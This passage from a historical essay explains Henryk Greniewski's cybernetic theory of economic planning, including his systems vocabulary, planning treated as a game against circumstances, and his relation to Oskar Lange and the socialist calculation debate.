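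The two men are easy to confuse because Marek also applied logic to circuits. In Romania in 1956, he published *Întrebuinţarea logicilor trivalente în teoria mecanismelor automate*, on three-valued logic in the theory of automatic mechanisms. *Algebry (m+n)-elementowe i ich zastosowania do układów przekaźnikowo-stykowych* (1958), on algebras for relay circuits, is by "M. Greniewski", presumably Marek, so it is not evidence of what Henryk had planned for his relay machine.

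## His cybernetics and its use in economic planning

Within a few years of giving up the computer group, Greniewski was writing about economics in the language of cybernetics. EconBiz lists his 1959 paper "Cybernetics and economic models". The next year Pergamon Press published *Cybernetics without mathematics* (Greniewski 1960), a translation of his Polish introduction to the subject. In 1961 Maria Kempisty-Goettig published an introduction to cybernetic models of whole economies. She was probably the M. Kempisty with whom Greniewski wrote another introduction in 1963.

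Cybernetics had only recently become respectable in the Soviet bloc. In their survey *Sześćdziesiąt lat cybernetyki i polskiej informatyki*, Sienkiewicz and Nowak quote an earlier definition of it as a "reactionary pseudoscience" and a weapon of imperialism. Cybernetics revived in the thaw after Stalin's death, partly because scholars saw it as a counterweight to the official philosophy, dialectical materialism.

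Greniewski's most distinctive contribution was to describe carrying out a plan as a game between the planner and circumstances. This gives a clear test of whether a plan is safe, but only if the planner already knows what each choice would yield.

### Systems, inputs and outputs

Lubański's *Filozoficzne aspekty cybernetyki* (1973), an essay in a Christian philosophy journal, sets out many of Greniewski's basic terms. It cites two Polish books, his 1963 introduction with Kempisty and *Cybernetyka niematematyczna* ("Non-mathematical cybernetics", 1969). Since the 1969 title is so close to that of the 1960 English book, the terms probably meant much the same in both.

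An input is any path by which something acts on a system, and an output is any path by which the system acts on something. The state of an input is a stimulus, and the state of an output is a reaction. A path by which a system acts on itself is both an internal input and an internal output. A system with no external inputs or outputs is absolutely isolated, and every other system is relatively isolated.

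This covers almost everything, from a clock to a ministry. The difficult part is deciding which paths to include, because a model of a factory that omits the railway bringing its coal will fail whenever the trains are late.

Inputs and outputs carry either information or supplies, which are roughly energy and materials. Passing on information is communication, and transforming supplies is control. The 1963 book, which Lubański cites here, seems to use "control" more loosely, for changing a situation. By these definitions, teaching is communication and bringing up a child is control.

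Wiener had warned that automation would devalue the human brain for simple, repetitive work, as the first industrial revolution had devalued the hand. Ziemian (2025) quotes this warning in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, a talk on the novelist Stanisław Lem. The definitions that Lubański takes from Greniewski apply the same terms to machines and people but contain no such forecast.

### Coupling and feedback

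The simplest systems have inputs and outputs with only two states, 0 for inactive and 1 for active. Lubański describes six kinds, citing the book with Kempisty:

| System | When its output is 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Retardator | Its input was 1 a fixed time earlier |
| Negator | Its input is 0 |
| Copier | Its only external input is 1 (every output repeats it) |
| Alternator | At least one input is 1 |
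| Conjunctor | All inputs are 1 |
| Equivalentor | All inputs are the same, whether 0 or 1 |

Four of these are devices that implement the functors "not", "or", "and" and "if and only if". The retardator has no counterpart in the propositional calculus, which does not involve time. Lubański notes that computer memories use such delays, and the mercury tubes that Greniewski's old group built worked this way.

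Systems can be coupled in three ways. In series, an output of one system is an input of the next, as when a mine supplies a power station. In parallel, one system feeds two others, as when one railway serves two factories. In feedback, two systems each have an output that is an input of the other. Lubański does not cite Greniewski for these definitions, which were common in cybernetics by then.

Even very simple systems can do something new when they are joined in a loop. Suppose a negator's output returns to its input after a delay of one second. If the input is 0 now, it will be 1 a second later and 0 a second after that, and it will keep alternating indefinitely. If a copier replaces the negator, the loop keeps its starting value and so stores one binary digit.

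Negative feedback keeps a system near a steady state, as a thermostat does in a refrigerator, while positive feedback drives it further away. Lubański's example of positive feedback is a calm conversation that ends with two people shouting each other down.

An economic planner can use negative feedback too, but the size of the correction matters. If a factory makes 60 units a month against a target of 80, and each month's correction closes half the gap, output rises to 70, then 75, then 77.5. If the correction is two and a half times the gap, output jumps to 110, falls to 35 and then swings more widely still. Engineers call this swinging "hunting", and Ziemian describes how Wiener's circle encountered it in their work on automatic control.

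### Planning as a game

Greniewski applied these ideas to planning in *Intention and Performance* (Greniewski 1965), an article in the American journal *Management Science*. He claims that the object of a plan is always a relatively isolated "prospective" (future) system. The goal is a certain state of the system's output. The means are the states of the controlled inputs, and the circumstances are the states of the uncontrolled inputs. Carrying out the plan is a two-person game between the planner and the circumstances.

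In an example that does not come from the article, a factory must produce at least 80 units. Its planner can order normal or extra stocks of coal but cannot control whether the next delivery arrives on time. Extra stocks take up space and labour, so they lower output when the delivery is on time.

| Planner's choice | Coal on time | Coal late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal stocks | 100 | 60 |
| Extra stocks | 90 | 85 |

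The highest output in the table comes from normal stocks, but output falls short of the goal if the coal is late. With extra stocks, output is at least 85 in both cases, so only they guarantee the goal. Let F(m, c) be the output for means m and circumstances c. The plan is safe if some m gives F(m, c) ≥ 80 for every c.

The same reasoning gives the highest target the planner can guarantee, which is 85, because the worst result is 60 with normal stocks and 85 with extra stocks. An opponent trying to reduce output would make the coal late, because that limits the planner to 85 at best, whereas punctual coal allows 100. The two players' best choices therefore produce 85, which game theorists call a saddle point. Neither player can do better by changing their choice alone, or by choosing at random.

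According to Greniewski, a planner can revise a plan only by changing the means or the goal, since the planner does not set the circumstances. If the planner chose normal stocks and then learns that the coal will be late, the planner can change the means, perhaps by borrowing coal from another factory, or lower the goal from 80 to 60.

A planner who can revise a plan can reach a goal that no fixed plan would guarantee. Suppose extra stocks yielded only 75 units when the coal arrived on time, and the other figures stayed the same. Neither choice would then guarantee 80 units. But a planner who could wait to learn whether the coal was on time would order normal stocks if it was and extra stocks if it was late, and would get 100 or 85 units. Revision helps because the planner needs only a workable choice for each circumstance, rather than a single choice that works in all of them.

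### An opponent without aims

In an ordinary game, a player can predict an opponent's move from the opponent's aims. Circumstances such as coal deliveries have no aims, so the planner has to predict them from evidence such as past deliveries and weather records. Treating circumstances as a player leaves out this evidence unless the planner adds probabilities to the game.

In the factory example, let p be the probability that the coal arrives on time. Average output is 60 + 40p with normal stocks and 85 + 5p with extra stocks. The two are equal when p is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the coal arrives on time more often than that, normal stocks produce more on average. With one late delivery in 100, normal stocks would yield 9,960 units over 100 periods and extra stocks 8,995, so the cautious planner would give up 965 units to protect output in the one period when the coal is late.

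That might still be the right decision. If other factories must stop whenever they receive fewer than 80 units, one failure could mean losing more than 965 units. The planner may also have no reliable probabilities, for example when a plant is new. In both cases it makes sense to look at the worst outcome, even though nobody is trying to bring it about.

Treating all circumstances as one player is also misleading because a real opponent can coordinate its moves, while separate suppliers usually fail for separate reasons. If ten suppliers are each late one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten will be late together on average once in ten billion periods. A planner who prepares for the worst combination may spend a great deal on a case that will almost certainly never occur.

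These objections apply to a planner who always assumes the worst. Greniewski does not commit himself to that rule in his summary of *Intention and Performance*, and his game would also work with probabilities. A more serious difficulty is that some of a planner's "circumstances" are people. The manager of a coal mine has aims and may change course on learning of the plan, so the game then needs a third player.

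### Lange and the Polish Cybernetic Society

Greniewski and Lange were colleagues in the economics faculty and were also connected through the Polish Cybernetic Society. Sienkiewicz and Nowak write that the society was formed on 21 May 1962 with Lange as its first president. They call Greniewski one of its founders but do not mention him holding an office. The society sponsored a book series, "Information and Control", which included Polish translations of Wiener's work.

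Lange was also a leading politician. Kowalik (1966), in *La praxéologie économique d'Oskar Lange*, describes him as a vice-president of the Council of State, Poland's collective head of state, and a member of the Party's higher bodies. His presidency gave cybernetics political protection that a logician could not have provided.

Greniewski also helped to explain cybernetics to the Party. *Cybernetyka (Przedmiot, metoda, zastosowanie)* (Greniewski, 1963) covered the field's subject, method and application in seven pages of *Nowe Drogi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee (Rudzińska, 1963, *Polskie Towarzystwo Socjologiczne*). The previous issue, in January, had carried speeches and a resolution from a Central Committee meeting on science and higher education. The timing may be a coincidence, but the article is good evidence that cybernetics had become acceptable to the Party, though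 not that the planning offices used it.

Oskar Lange's introduction to economic cybernetics came out in 1965, the year he died. In 1966, Greniewski published "Cybernetyka ekonomiczna w ujęciu Oskara Langego" ("Economic cybernetics as conceived by Oskar Lange"). Greniewski clearly took Lange's approach seriously, but he was not necessarily a follower.

Their starting points differ. Sowińska, who cites Lange's introduction, describes a form of regulation in which a regulator receives the output of a system and corrects deviations through feedback. Such a regulator acts after something has gone wrong, whereas the planner in *Intention and Performance* considers all the possible circumstances and chooses the means beforehand. Revising a plan combines the two approaches, because the planner then also responds to information about how the system is performing.

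### Information and incentives

The best argument for cybernetic planning on a national scale follows from Greniewski's distinction between controlled and uncontrolled inputs, though the argument is not his. One planner may control an input that another cannot. The factory cannot make the coal arrive on time, but a ministry in charge of the mines and railways might be able to. If so, punctual coal is one of the ministry's means, and it can combine this with normal stocks to get 100 units, when the factory alone could guarantee only 85.

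Lange's view of the socialist economy fits this argument well. Kowalik explains that Lange saw a plan as a hierarchy of goals. The top goal, for the whole economy, was the largest possible national income. The means to that goal become goals for the level below, and so on down to the single enterprise. Delivering coal on time, for example, would be a goal for the railway and a means for the factory. Lange argued that under capitalism each firm pursues its own profit and nobody pursues a goal for society as a whole.

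The Polish economists Michał Kalecki and Kazimierz Łaski objected to the choice of national income as the goal, because they thought a socialist economy should aim at consumption. This criticism does not apply to Greniewski's theory, which allows any state of the output to be the goal. For the same reason, the theory cannot help a government decide between consumption and investment.

Lange's better-known critics attacked an earlier theory. Winczewski (2019) reviews the dispute in *Oskar Lange i debata kalkulacyjna. Spojrzenie po latach*. It began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. Without private ownership, he argued, the means of production would have no market prices, so planners could not compare the costs of different methods. Lange answered that a planning office could find suitable prices by trial and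 error, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses.

Friedrich Hayek, and later Jesús Huerta de Soto, objected that prices which changed rarely would be poor guides to decisions, while frequent changes would overwhelm the planners with data. Winczewski replies that Lange probably meant small corrections during a planning period and revised prices for the next. Other critics pointed out that managers could influence the official prices by changing how much they produced. Lange knew of this danger and relied on supervision by workers and trade unions.

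None of this was aimed at Greniewski, whose planning game has no prices, and Lange himself later moved from the price model towards more centralised ones. But *Intention and Performance* has its own versions of both problems.

The information problem is that someone has to fill in the table. The factory example needs only four figures, but with ten yes-or-no choices for the planner and ten yes-or-no circumstances, the table has 2²⁰ entries, or more than a million. A formula can replace the table if engineers understand the production process well enough. Lange maintained that socialist managers would know the technical possibilities as well as capitalist ones do. But the planner cannot tell from such knowledge whether extra coal would be worth more in another factory. Mises thought this kind of comparison required prices.

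The incentive problem is that the people who know the figures may gain by misreporting them. Suppose the factory's manager wants an easy target and reports that extra stocks yield 75 or 70 units, when the true figures are 90 and 85. The planner, reasoning correctly from the false figures, will conclude that no choice secures 80 and that the highest safe target is 70. The factory will then beat its target by at least 15 units and look efficient. A larger ministry would not solve this by itself, because it would depend on reports from even more managers.

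### Readers in Poland and abroad

Greniewski's cybernetics spread more widely than most of his logic. An English translation and a 1965 article in *Management Science* made it available to Western readers, but there is little sign of how they used it. The economics index EconPapers lists no citations of the article, though this is weak evidence because such indexes cover older literature poorly.

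In Poland, his vocabulary was also used outside economics. Lubański, writing for philosophers a year after Greniewski's death, used it to argue that cybernetics gave very different sciences a common language. Lubański also quoted the American mathematician Richard Bellman, who doubted that a single cybernetic theory could solve all the problems of large systems.

Sienkiewicz and Nowak are harsher about the 1960s fashion for applying simple cybernetic models uncritically to other fields, with results they find especially glaring in the humanities and social sciences. They do not accuse Greniewski of this, but his definition of control, which includes bringing up a child, is open to the same criticism. His planning theory is easier to defend because it adds a usable test to the new vocabulary.

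By the early 1970s, arguments over whether cybernetics was a science were giving way to more practical work. On 30 May 1972, five weeks after Greniewski died, six scholars presented a report to the Polish Academy of Sciences on the role of cybernetics in the country's development. According to Sienkiewicz and Nowak, the report's priorities were areas of mathematics, including mathematical logic, along with systems analysis, control theory and computing.
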